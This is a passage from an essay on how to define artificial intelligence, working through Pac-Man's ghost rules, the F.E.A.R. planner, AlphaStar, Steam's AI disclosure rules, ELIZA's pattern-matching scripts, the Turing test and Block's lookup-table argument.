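| Pinky (pink) | The tile four ahead of Pac-Man | (6, 20) |
| Inky (cyan) | The end of a line that runs from Blinky to the tile two ahead of Pac-Man, and then as far again | (3, 24) |
| Clyde (orange) | Pac-Man's tile from eight or more tiles away, otherwise the target for Clyde's own corner | Clyde's corner |

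The tile two ahead of Pac-Man is (8, 20), which is five tiles to the left of Blinky and four below. Moving another five tiles left and four down gives Inky's target, (3, 24). Clyde is five columns and four rows from Pac-Man, a distance of $\sqrt{5^2 + 4^2} \approx 6.4$ tiles. This is less than eight, so Clyde heads for the corner.

Now suppose that Blinky's tile is a junction with exits up, left and right, and that Blinky came into it from below. The program made its choice one tile earlier, at (13, 17), by comparing the squared distances from the tiles beyond the exits to Pac-Man:

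$$\begin{aligned} \text{up, from } (13, 15)&: \quad 3^2 + 5^2 = 34 \\ \text{left, from } (12, 16)&: \quad 2^2 + 4^2 = 20 \\ \text{right, from } (14, 16)&: \quad 4^2 + 4^2 = 32 \end{aligned}$$

Blinky therefore goes left. Going back down would have scored 18, better than the other three directions, but the ban on reversing rules it out. The program doesn't check where the left-hand corridor leads. If the corridor bends round to the top of the maze, Blinky will still follow it at least as far as the next junction.

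Pinky's and Inky's targets are wrong when Pac-Man faces up, because of a programming error that The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Pac-Man (Arcade)* traces through the code. The game stores a direction as a horizontal byte and a vertical byte. A byte holds only numbers from 0 to 255, so 255 stands for −1, one tile up. To find the tile four ahead, the program multiplies both bytes by four as if they were a single number. Four times 255 is 1,020, which is 3 × 256 + 252. The 252 correctly stands for −4, but the 3 carries into the horizontal byte. When the program adds the result to Pac-Man's position, the vertical part overflows again (for example, 20 + 252 = 256 + 16) and carries one more. The game counts columns from the right, so these carries move the target four tiles to the left as well as four tiles up.

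If Pac-Man faced up in the example, Pinky's target would be (6, 16) instead of (10, 16). Inky's would be (3, 20) instead of (7, 20), because the tile two ahead of Pac-Man would shift two tiles left and extending Inky's line would double the error. A player who didn't know about the mistake could easily take its effect for one of Pinky's habits.

### Ambush, teamwork and personality

Players see the ghosts as four characters. Bandai Namco's *Untold Stories of the Creation of PAC-MAN* (2021) gives their English character names as Shadow, Speedy, Bashful and Pokey. seanmonstar's *Pac-Man Ghost Behavior* translates the Japanese names roughly as "chaser", "ambusher", "whimsical" and "feigning ignorance".

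Pinky seems to set ambushes because it heads for a tile in front of Pac-Man, which often brings it out of a side corridor ahead of the player. But when Pac-Man runs straight at Pinky from close by, the target tile falls behind Pinky, so Pinky turns off at the next junction if it can. Experienced players exploit this by briefly reversing towards Pinky just before it reaches a turning. Clyde appears to lose its nerve because it turns away when it gets within eight tiles of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man stays still in a suitable spot, Clyde can keep approaching and turning away for as long as chase mode lasts. Inky seems whimsical because its target depends on the positions of both Pac-Man and Blinky, and a player who is watching Pac-Man and Inky may not be watching Blinky.

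The ghosts' apparent teamwork has a similar explanation. Blinky follows Pac-Man and Pinky aims ahead of him, so the two often close in from both sides. In *Extracting AI Technologies From Past Digital Games*, Miyake and Toriumi call this "indirect cooperation" because the ghosts don't communicate directly. The closest they come is that Inky's rule uses Blinky's position, though Blinky's rule doesn't take Inky into account.

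The program doesn't learn, so a trick that has worked against Pinky a hundred times will work again. It doesn't plan either, since it chooses each move by comparing at most three neighbouring tiles, without calculating later moves or Pac-Man's possible replies. It sets Pinky's target four tiles ahead of Pac-Man, which looks like a prediction but takes no account of what the player usually does at a given corner.

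People who play for long enough learn that the ghosts respond to the same moves in the same way, and many use this to memorise whole routes through the maze. Pittman reports that Billy Mitchell, who in 1999 became the first person to achieve a perfect score, relied on knowing how each ghost behaves instead of memorising routes. So whether the ghosts seem to make decisions depends partly on how well the player knows them, and a beginner and a champion could disagree about whether the same machine meets the criterion.

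### Triangles that seemed to fight

Long before Pac-Man, psychologists had shown that even simple moving shapes can look as if they have intentions. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes that showed only a large triangle, a small triangle, a disc and a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. They photographed cardboard cutouts on a glass plate, moving them slightly between shots. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of women undergraduates.

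The 34 women in the first group had only to "write down what happened in the picture". One described it almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the second man while the first smashes up the room in a rage.

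Heider and Simmel told the second group, of 36, to treat the movements as the actions of people, and asked questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" Thirty-five of them (97 per cent) described it with words like aggressive, mean or bad-tempered. Thirty-three said that the disc went into the house for a reason such as fear or the need for shelter. These figures show that viewers agreed closely about which personality went with which movements. Because the instructions told viewers to see the shapes as people, the figures don't show that they would do so without prompting.

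A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a prisoner escaping execution, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child.

Heider and Simmel attributed many of these judgements to how the shapes moved. The small triangle and the disc seemed to be allies because they often moved together and left together. The large triangle seemed strong because it hit the small one more often and drove it backwards. The ghosts' movements provide similar cues, such as Blinky's steady pursuit from behind. Their eyes also point in the direction they are moving, so they appear to look where they are going.

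The experiment used one film, made to suggest a drama, and all the viewers were women students, so we can't infer from it how often people in general see intentions in moving shapes. But it does show that seeming to make decisions isn't sufficient for being AI. Nearly everyone in the first group saw the triangles as acting on purpose, and nobody would call pieces of cardboard artificial intelligence.

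A defender could reply that Heider and Simmel made the real decisions behind the film when they chose where to put the cardboard. The criterion could then require a system to respond sensibly to events that its makers didn't arrange in advance. This excludes the triangles, which move the same way whatever anyone does in front of the screen. The ghosts pass, because their routes change when the player's do, and players constantly create situations that nobody at Namco had worked through. But the thermostat passes too, since it responds to weather that no engineer foresaw.

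### What the makers thought they were making

Toru Iwatani, the designer of Pac-Man, explained where the four behaviours came from in an interview with Youichiro Miyake, an AI researcher at the games company Square Enix. The interview appeared in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence as Iwatani, Miyake and Takahashi's *ゲーム AI の原点『パックマン』はいかにして生み出されたのか* (2019), a title that calls Pac-Man the origin of game AI. The issue's contents page, *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 34 No.1 (Jan. 2019)*, also lists a comment by Iwatani and Miyake on the issue's cover, titled "PAC-MAN, the Origin of Game AI".

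At first, all four ghosts were red and behaved in the same way. They ended up following Pac-Man in a line, so the way ahead was always safe and players never had the thrill of being surrounded. Iwatani asked the programmer, Shigeo Funaki, for an algorithm that would surround Pac-Man with the ghosts as far as possible, and Funaki devised the four separate behaviours. Iwatani says that the team didn't use the words "AI" or "intelligence" at the time, but talked about the ghosts having different personalities. He hadn't heard the term "artificial intelligence", and was surprised to learn from Miyake that people saw elements of it in his work. The following year, in an interview with Shinno (2020) in *Pac-Man Turns 40*, he described Funaki's solution as "an AI-like algorithm".

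Iwatani also said in 2019 that the orange ghost moves at random, and that the team therefore gave it a name suggesting a slow youngest child. Decades earlier, in an interview reproduced by MAMEWorld (1986), he described the red and pink ghosts and then said that the others "move more at random". But the code has no such randomness in chase mode. Pittman and The Cutting Room Floor both document that Clyde, the orange ghost, follows a fixed rule based on whether it is within eight tiles of Pac-Man. In 2020, Iwatani said that the orange ghost approaches Pac-Man and retreats when it gets too close, which matches that rule.

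The confusion may come from the game's design documents. Miyake and Toriumi worked from the published specification and also describe the orange ghost as moving randomly in some circumstances, though they say it chases when near Pac-Man and wanders when far away. The disassembled code is better evidence, because a finished program can differ from its specification and Iwatani said in the 1986 interview that he was not a programmer. If the game's designer could describe a fixed rule as random, an ordinary player has little chance of working out from the screen how a ghost chooses its turns.

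### Whether the ghosts should count

People who count the ghosts as AI can point out that the program, unlike the thermostat, compares options before it acts. On this view, the ghosts' decisions are real as well as apparent. But a program that finds the cheapest of three train tickets also compares options, so a definition that requires only comparison would be far too broad.

Miyake and Toriumi sort Pac-Man's techniques into "character AI", which controls individual characters, and "meta-AI", which controls the game as a whole. Under meta-AI they include the timetable of attacks and retreats, the rules for releasing more ghosts as Pac-Man eats dots, and the table of speeds. They accept that these techniques were not originally known as AI, but argue that people can now recognise them as such, and that designers can apply them to many other games. Their argument supports including the game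 in the history of what the games industry now calls AI, but it doesn't show that each technique is AI in any wider sense. The timetable, for example, switches between two states at fixed times, as a central heating timer does.

The team's silence about AI, however, is weak evidence that the ghosts aren't AI. People can build a thing before they have a name for it, and Iwatani suggests in the interview that industry came first and scholarship followed. The program's short length is weak evidence too. Pittman says that the team created "the illusion of complex pathfinding" with very simple logic and very little code, yet calls the same code the "ghost A.I. routines". A programmer could write the same rules in more code without changing what the ghosts do, so a program's shortness shouldn't rule out its being AI.

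A better objection, suggested by the word "illusion", is that a ghost seems to know its way through the maze, but the program never works out a route. In Pittman's example, two exits are equally far from the target in a straight line, and the ghost goes left because of the tie-break order, although a person can see at once that going down is better. Miyake and Toriumi agree that the game has no pathfinding, and suggest that calculating the shortest path would improve the ghosts' routes. This objection rests on a difference between what the ghosts appear to do and what they actually do, not on the program's size or what anyone called it.

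Another objection is that the intelligence behind the ghosts belongs to Iwatani and Funaki. Miyake writes in *Researching AI Technologies Created in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s* that the ghosts surround the player but leave one escape route. Iwatani says that he introduced the pauses between attacks because constant pursuit would be unpleasant, and that he designed them by imagining the player's feelings.

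This makes it hard to apply Russell and Norvig's standard that an agent is intelligent if it does the right thing for its objective. If the objective is to catch Pac-Man, giving up the chase for seven seconds at a time is a poor strategy. The rules work very well if the objective is to entertain the player, but nothing in the program measures enjoyment. The program follows rules based on Iwatani's judgement, made in advance, of what players would enjoy.

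But every rule-based system carries out judgements that people made in advance. Anyone who excludes the ghosts because Iwatani and Funaki did the thinking should also exclude a medical expert system, whose rules came from doctors. Someone who accepts expert systems needs another reason to exclude the ghosts, perhaps that chasing Pac-Man through a maze takes less expertise than diagnosing an infection. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how hard the task is, not whether the system seems to make decisions.

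The criterion is also too narrow. A program that turns recorded speech into text doesn't seem to be deciding anything, yet most people would call it AI. A defender could say that it decides which word each sound belongs to, but nobody sees those decisions, so a definition that counted them would no longer be about appearances.

Someone who excludes the ghosts from AI only because they don't plan would have to include Blinky, the red ghost, if a programmer gave him a real pathfinding algorithm. Blinky would then take the shortest route to Pac-Man instead of the exit that looks nearest to him. In many corridors the two would be the same, and a player might notice only that Blinky had become harder to escape.

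## Scripted and planning opponents in later games

A player can't easily tell whether an enemy has worked out a route or has only headed in the right direction, but a programmer who reads the code can. Studios seldom publish how the enemies in their games work, but Monolith Productions did for its 2005 shooter F.E.A.R. Jeff Orkin, who worked on the enemies, described them in two papers, and the studio later released a development kit containing the enemies' code.

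In F.E.A.R., the player fights squads of soldiers who take cover, dive through windows and shout to one another. According to *Planning for millions of NPCs in Real-Time*, by Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, F.E.A.R. was the first video game to generate the behaviour of its NPCs (non-player characters, which the computer controls) by planning in real time. Anyone who excludes the ghosts in Pac-Man from AI because they don't plan has a reason to include these soldiers.

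### A state machine with three states

Game programmers often control characters with a *finite state machine*, which is a list of states and rules for moving between them. A guard might patrol until it hears a noise, then search, then attack if it sees the player. Each change of state follows a condition–action rule, and the ghosts in Pac-Man change modes in the same way.

The rules multiply as designers add behaviour. Five states allow up to 5 × 4 = 20 transitions, and twenty states allow 380. In an earlier Monolith game, No One Lives Forever 2, each of a character's goals contained its own state machine. Orkin (2006) recalls in *Three States and a Plan* that when a player shot a character working at a desk, the character finished working, stood up, pushed in the chair and only then fell dead. This happened because the state machine for working had to finish before the one for dying could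 start.

The state machine that controls the soldiers in F.E.A.R. has only three states. In one they move somewhere, in another they play an animation, and the third is a variant of the second that takes its animation from an object in the game's database. Orkin says that "all A.I. ever do is move around and play animations". Taking cover, for example, is moving to a spot and then playing a crouching animation. The state machine alone makes the soldiers look simpler than they are, because a separate planner chooses the destinations and animations.

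### How the planner puts a plan together

The planner descends from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. STRIPS represented the world as a set of logical statements and searched for a sequence of actions that would make a goal true. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) repeats an example from Fikes and Nilsson in which a robot pushes an object from one place to another. The action has a precondition (the box is at the door) and effects (the box is at the window and no longer at the door).

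Orkin made four changes to make the method practical in a game. Every action has a numerical weight, which lets the planner prefer one plan to another. A fixed list of values, such as whether the weapon is loaded, replaces the open-ended set of statements. An action can also run extra code to check something that would take too much computation to track constantly, such as whether a safe escape route exists. Finally, an action's effects take time. When a soldier carries out a step, the action puts the state machine into the right state and gives it a destination or an animation.

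Orkin (2005), in *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, works through an example. A soldier with a loaded gun has the goal of killing the player, and these are the actions that matter:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Weapon is loaded | Target is dead | 5 |
| AttackFromCover | Weapon is loaded, soldier is at cover | Target is dead | 1 |
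| GotoNode | None that matter here | Soldier is at cover | 1 |
| Reload | None that matter here | Weapon is loaded | 1 |

The planner works backwards from the goal with A\*, a standard search method. For each partial plan, it adds the cost of the actions so far, $g$, to the number of conditions that the plan has still to meet, $h$. It then extends the plan with the lowest total. Two actions would kill the target:

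$$\begin{aligned} \text{Attack}&: \quad g + h = 5 + 0 = 5 \\ \text{AttackFromCover}&: \quad g + h = 1 + 1 = 2 \end{aligned}$$

AttackFromCover has one unmet condition, because the soldier isn't at cover yet. The planner extends this plan because it has the lower total, and adds GotoNode, which meets the condition. The total rises to 2 and no conditions remain, so the soldier goes to cover and fires from there. If the gun were empty, both plans would also need Reload, and the plan with cover would still have the lower total, 3 against 6. If the soldier knew of no usable cover, the planner would use Attack instead.

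The soldier is cautious because Attack has a cost of 5. At the default cost of 1, Attack would have the lower total and the soldier would shoot from the open. Orkin raised the cost because the team wanted the characters to "look intelligent". In this respect the soldiers, like the ghosts, carry out a judgement that somebody made in advance. But nobody had to write the rule "go to cover, then fire", because the program assembled that sequence from separate descriptions of what each action requires and does.

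This matters most when a plan fails. In another of Orkin's examples, a character runs to attack the player, who slams an office door and blocks it. The character kicks the door, but it stays shut, and the program records that nobody can get through. The program then makes a new plan, and the character goes round the side of the office and in through a window. Unlike the thermostat wired to an air conditioner, this program tries a different action when the first doesn't have the expected effect.

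Some of the results surprised the developers. Soldiers too far from a grenade to be in danger turned their heads to watch it land, although nobody had programmed them to. The escape actions didn't apply at that distance, so the planner used one the team had intended for looking towards noises.

Even so, a planner doesn't guarantee impressive behaviour. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The rat has no way of attacking, so the planner finds no plan for killing the enemy and it keeps patrolling. Anyone who counts the soldier as AI because it has a planner must count the rat too.

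### Flanking and calls for reinforcements

A different part of the program groups nearby soldiers into squads and gives each squad at most one joint task at a time. In one of the four tasks, soldiers move to cover nearer the player while another keeps firing. Orkin says that the team built this part informally, without the planner. An order becomes one more goal for the soldier who receives it, and the planner works out how to achieve it unless something more urgent comes up, such as a grenade. The soldiers do coordinate when one fires while the others advance, but people designed that coordination in advance.

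Orkin later explained that the game has no flanking routine, although a designer diary on GameSpot had promised opponents who would "flank you" and players saw them do it. When the player's shots make a soldier's cover useless, the squad program may send the soldier to new cover on the far side of a wall. The shortest route may go round the back and bring the soldier out beside the player. If two soldiers move up on opposite sides, they seem to be carrying out a pincer attack, but each is only going to the next piece of cover.

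Spoken lines strengthen the impression. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, but Monolith wrote no code to send any. The player soon meets more soldiers further into the level and assumes they are answering the call. The program also picks the soldiers' lines after it has settled what the squad will do, so they seem to follow each other's orders, and one player wrote on a forum that they "actually DO what they're told".

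TechRepublic's *Video games and the current state of AI* recounts how its writer learned to exploit the flanking by attacking half a squad at a time, and felt that the computer was attempting "a true strategy". After reading Orkin's paper, the writer described the method as using state machines "to imitate an intelligence". That description fits the flanking, but not the character who gives up on the door and tries the window, because in that case the program searches for another way to reach the goal.

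### Two opponents for StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Programmers scripted the game's built-in computer opponents by hand. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind instead trained an opponent, called AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the training.

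They first trained a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, to imitate human players by predicting what they would do next. The training data was 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. They then trained it further on 16,000 games that highly rated players had won. In one of the game's match-ups, the resulting program beat the built-in opponent at its Elite level 96 per cent of the time.

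Next came reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Versions of AlphaStar played one another, and each received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program that only plays its latest self can go round in circles, since strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The team therefore kept a league of old versions, and added "exploiters" that trained to find weaknesses in the others. In about half of its training games, a main version $A$ met an earlier player $B$ with a probability proportional to

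$$(1 - P[A \text{ beats } B])^p$$

where $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If $p$ is 2, an opponent that $A$ beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, and one that $A$ beats half the time has a weight of 0.25. $A$ is then 25 times as likely to meet the harder opponent.

After 44 days, the training league had created almost 900 players. DeepMind entered the final versions anonymously in the game's online rankings, with limits on how fast they could act and how much of the map they could see at once. The final versions reached the top league and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. A version trained only by imitation ranked above 84 per cent. The experiment didn't measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar's habits by playing it repeatedly.

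AlphaStar and the scripted opponents do the same job, and people call both of them AI. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduces the program as "the first AI" to reach the top league of a popular esport, which implies that weaker opponents were AI too. Anyone who looked inside would see that programmers wrote the scripted opponents' strategies while training produced AlphaStar's, but this is a difference in how the strategies came about. The versions DeepMind tested were snapshots from training, so they could not learn from a defeat any more than a script could.

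A definition that requires learning would include AlphaStar and exclude the scripted opponents. It should also exclude the soldiers in F.E.A.R., since *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* (2010) notes that game characters with planners could not yet learn. But Franklin and Graesser define learning as changing behaviour because of past experience, and by that definition a character who remembers that a door is blocked has learned something.

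### What the games industry means by AI

AlphaStar's main reward was for winning, which isn't what a studio wants from an enemy. Dill (2013) writes in *What is Game AI?* that game AI "should be about one thing and one thing only", which is helping developers create a compelling experience for the player. An opponent at AlphaStar's final level would defeat nearly everyone who bought the game, and O'Reilly's *Introduction to Game AI* warns, in a discussion of letting computer opponents cheat, that players lose interest if they think their efforts are futile.

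A studio could use a weaker version, but it would still have trouble predicting what the program might do. *The Challenge of Believability in Video Games* lists predictability among the advantages of state machines, because designers can foresee problems and prevent them. Designers also want players to understand what an enemy is doing. When a soldier in F.E.A.R. stays put under fire, the player may think the soldier is stupid, so Monolith had such soldiers shout that they have nowhere to go.

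In the industry, "an A.I." often means the character, as Grand Text Auto (2008) notes when quoting Orkin. By this usage the rat is an A.I. because the computer controls it, regardless of how its code works. The term is less clear as the name of a field. Lewis and Dill, in *Game AI Appreciation, Revisited*, report that even leading experts find it hard to say what game AI includes. Game Developer's *When artificial intelligence in video games becomes artificially intelligent* describes an audience of game AI developers laughing at a prediction that the next giant leap in game AI would be "actually artificial intelligence". Many of them saw their craft as separate from the rest of AI.

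*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) lists several loose uses of the term "AI". One is for "very simple programs that give the illusion of intelligence", such as the "game AIs" that control computer players. The roadmap adds that "AI" in such cases just means a program whose behaviour is more interesting than usual, so what counts as AI will change as programs improve.

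This description fits the calls for reinforcements well, but not the planner, which uses a method from an AI research laboratory to solve problems its programmers hadn't worked through. It fits AlphaStar even less, though AlphaStar also plays a computer game. A program's use in a game is therefore weak evidence that its intelligence is an illusion.

### Steam's disclosure rules

Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, uses "AI" in a much narrower sense. Since January 2024 it has required developers to disclose their use of AI, and each game's store page shows much of what they disclose. Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* reports that Valve revised the wording in January 2026 to clarify that it isn't concerned with the time developers save by using AI-powered tools.

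Developers must now answer yes or no to whether their game uses *generative* AI, which is software that produces material such as text, pictures or sound. The revised form, quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, covers content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, narrative and translations. It also covers the store page. Valve's *Content Survey* separates content that developers make with AI tools beforehand from content that the tools create while the game is running. For the second kind, developers must also describe their safeguards against illegal material. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) confirms that the form still focused on content for players in November 2026, when Valve said that its reviewers check these disclosures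 before release.

Valve's wording doesn't mention scripted enemies and gives developers no reason to disclose them. A state machine and the planner in F.E.A.R. both select from existing animations and recorded lines. If a studio used generative AI to produce a soldier's voice, it would have to disclose that even if the soldier never moved. The same applies if a language model helped generate the soldier's lines during play. An opponent like AlphaStar is harder to place. It learned its strategy, but it produces moves, and Valve's examples of content are things that players look at, read or listen to.

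Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, whose store competes with Valve's, objects that an AI label makes no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI in their production. If Valve had meant "AI" in the industry's older sense, the label would have been useless from the start, since it would apply to almost every game with a computer-controlled enemy.

### Searching for a plan or looking it up

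Valve's rule is fairly easy to apply because it specifies a kind of software, and a studio knows whether it used any. Similarly, one can check whether an opponent searches by inspecting its code, and whether it learned by consulting its developers' records. Someone must still decide how much searching or learning is enough, and opponents in F.E.A.R. often had very little searching to do.

In *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) modified the game to record every plan and analysed about three hours and 45 minutes of play. The planner produced 6,679 plans containing 9,781 actions, or about 1.5 per plan. One two-step plan, to go somewhere and use an object there, accounted for 35 per cent of the plans. The planner also made 393 plans for one rat, many long after the player had left it behind in a tunnel. A plan with one action is not very different from a condition–action rule, though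 the planner may have compared it with other plans first.

Since some plans kept recurring, Jacopin asked whether a game should store them in a table and look them up instead of searching each time. Orkin writes that programmers could have produced any particular behaviour in F.E.A.R. with existing techniques. But Monolith, which had only one AI programmer, adopted planning because the combinations of behaviours had become too complicated to manage by hand.

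If Monolith had stored a table with a plan for every situation that could arise, the soldiers would behave exactly as before, but the finished game would no longer plan. Someone who calls the soldiers AI because they plan would have to say they were no longer AI, although no player could notice the change. Someone who still calls them AI must be relying on their behaviour or on how the table was made. But the code in the finished game would be the same whether a planning program had filled in the table at Monolith's office or a programmer had done it by hand.

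## ELIZA and the Turing test: imitating people as the criterion

If we define AI as software that imitates people, a program qualifies by resembling a person, whether it searches for its answers or looks them up. ELIZA, one of the earliest programs to resemble a person in conversation, worked by matching patterns of words. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that he named it after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to speak like a lady in the play *Pygmalion*.

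### How ELIZA builds a reply

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) presents both the method and a complete *script*, a file of keywords and rules that the program reads when it starts. With this script, the program replies roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, mostly by turning patients' statements into questions. The script contains all the rules for conversation, so a different script gives the program a different character or language. Scripts in Welsh and German already existed.

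ELIZA scans the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word. Some words have a fixed replacement, so "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". Some words are keywords, which can be ranked, and the program bases its reply on the highest-ranked one. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "I know everybody laughed at me." A reply based on "I" would be dull, so the script ranks "everybody" higher, and the program responds with a question about who in particular the user is thinking of. "Computer" has a rank of 50, while no word unrelated to machines ranks above 15, so a user who mentions a computer will probably get a question about whether computers worry them.

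Each keyword comes with *decomposition patterns*, which cut the sentence into numbered parts, and each pattern comes with *reassembly rules*, which make a reply from those parts. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "My mother takes care of me." After the replacements, this reads "your mother takes care of you". The keyword is "my", and its first pattern looks for "your" with a family member somewhere after it. The script has labelled "mother" as a family word, so the pattern fits:

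| Part | What the pattern allows | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any words, or none | Nothing |
| 2 | "Your" | your |
| 3 | Any words, or none | Nothing |
| 4 | A family word | mother |
| 5 | Any words, or none | takes care of you |

This pattern has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in order to avoid repetition. It had already used the first, "Tell me more about your family", when the user mentioned learning to get along with her mother. The second rule is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so the program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you". The user answers "My father", and the third rule, "Your" followed by part 4, produces "Your father". When she later says that her father is afraid of everybody, the fourth rule produces "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". The replies come in the order in which Weizenbaum listed the rules,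 although they seem to follow the conversation. If the user had typed "My mother died last year" instead of the sentence about being cared for, the program would have printed "Who else in your family died last year".

When a sentence contains no keyword, the program usually prints a remark that fits anything, such as "Please go on", but it can also use a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it. Early in the conversation, the user says "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types the single word "Bullies", which isn't in the script, and the program prints a stored question asking whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program prints the question only because it found no keyword, but it looks as though a listener has connected two parts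 of her story.

The published conversation is close to what the program produces. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running the original code, recovered from Weizenbaum's archives, with the 1966 script. The output matched the published dialogue except in two places.

### What users believed and what Weizenbaum concluded

Some users were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum called this a striking form of Turing's test. Some also wanted privacy while they used it, which is where IEEE Spectrum's article gets its title.

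Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview as ELIZA's setting because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. Weizenbaum points out that this assumption comes from the patient, whether or not it is true. ELIZA's users supplied the background knowledge and insight themselves and then credited the program with them.

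Weizenbaum concluded that it is easy to create an illusion of understanding, and he saw a danger in this because people were starting to base important decisions on computer output. He thought the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, not just to keep a conversation going. ELIZA discards nearly everything the user types. A program that understood more might remember that a man had said he was not married, notice when he later mentioned his wife, and infer that he was widowed, divorced or confused.

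In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added that neither people nor machines can understand anything absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. By that standard, ELIZA may understand enough to keep a person talking, but hardly enough to advise them.

Weizenbaum hoped that explaining ELIZA would make readers stop seeing it as intelligent and regard it as a curiosity. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he never intended to build a chatbot, and wanted to study how people come to see intelligence in such a program. Bernie Cosell then wrote a copy in another programming language, Lisp. That copy spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and ELIZA instead became a famous example of AI.

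For the users it fooled, ELIZA met the criterion of behaving like a person. Anyone who thinks ELIZA is just a set of tricks, and not intelligent, will conclude that the criterion is too broad. A defender of the criterion can answer that these users had no reason to be suspicious, and that a program should have to convince people who are trying to expose it.

### What Turing proposed in 1950

Alan Turing had described such a test in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He begins with the question "Can machines think?", finds it too vague to discuss usefully, and asks instead whether a machine could do well at a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Both witnesses try to pass as the person.

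Turing defends the replacement by arguing that people and machines should be judged alike. We judge other people's thinking by what they say and do, so if a machine answers as well as a person on any subject the interrogator raises, it would be unfair to demand further proof from the machine alone.

Turing proposed his test as, at most, a sufficient condition for thinking. He accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and such a machine could fail the test. He wasn't defining artificial intelligence, a term that didn't yet exist. People who turn his test into a definition of AI add the claim that passing is necessary.

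Turing didn't set a pass mark either. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his often-quoted figure was a separate prediction that, around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could perform perfectly in the Turing test without being intelligent. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could converse sensibly about poetry, football or the interrogator's own last remark, but Block did not consider it intelligent because it would only be looking up its replies.

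The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. After 20 turns, the table must cover

$$1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$$

conversations, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Block had an answer to this. A definition is supposed to say what intelligence is, and an imaginary case can refute it as well as a real one, just as an imaginary married bachelor would refute a definition of "bachelor" that admitted him.

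In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted part of this and defended a weaker claim, that passing a long enough test is strong evidence of intelligence, even though it isn't what intelligence consists of. The table is too big to fit in the universe, so any real machine that passes such a test must be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. Other defenders say that a sensible conversation with Block's machine would still reveal the intelligence of the people who wrote the table. Block agreed, and took this to show that the intelligence wasn't the machine's.

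One could still call any machine that can discuss anything intelligent, but only by disregarding how it works. Shieber's version is easier to accept, though it depends on the length of the test. With four turns instead of 20, the same calculation gives $10^{12}$ conversations, whose replies might fit on a few hard drives. Patterns like ELIZA's would shrink the table further, since one rule covers every remark of the same form.

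### ELIZA against language models

Two experiments tested ELIZA alongside large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran the earlier one, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, on a website with players recruited through social media. Each interrogator chatted with one witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. The analysis covered 4,730 games.

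Interrogators took the real people for human in 66 per cent of games. They took GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for human in 49.7 per cent of games with the most successful set of instructions and 6 per cent with the least successful. ELIZA reached 22 per cent, while OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5 reached 20 per cent at best.

ELIZA's lead means little, because it is only two percentage points and the figures come from 171 and 79 games. When Jones and Bergen counted only each interrogator's first game, ELIZA fell to 15 per cent and the same version of GPT-3.5 rose to 26. The two still came remarkably close, given that GPT-3.5 could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA could do neither.

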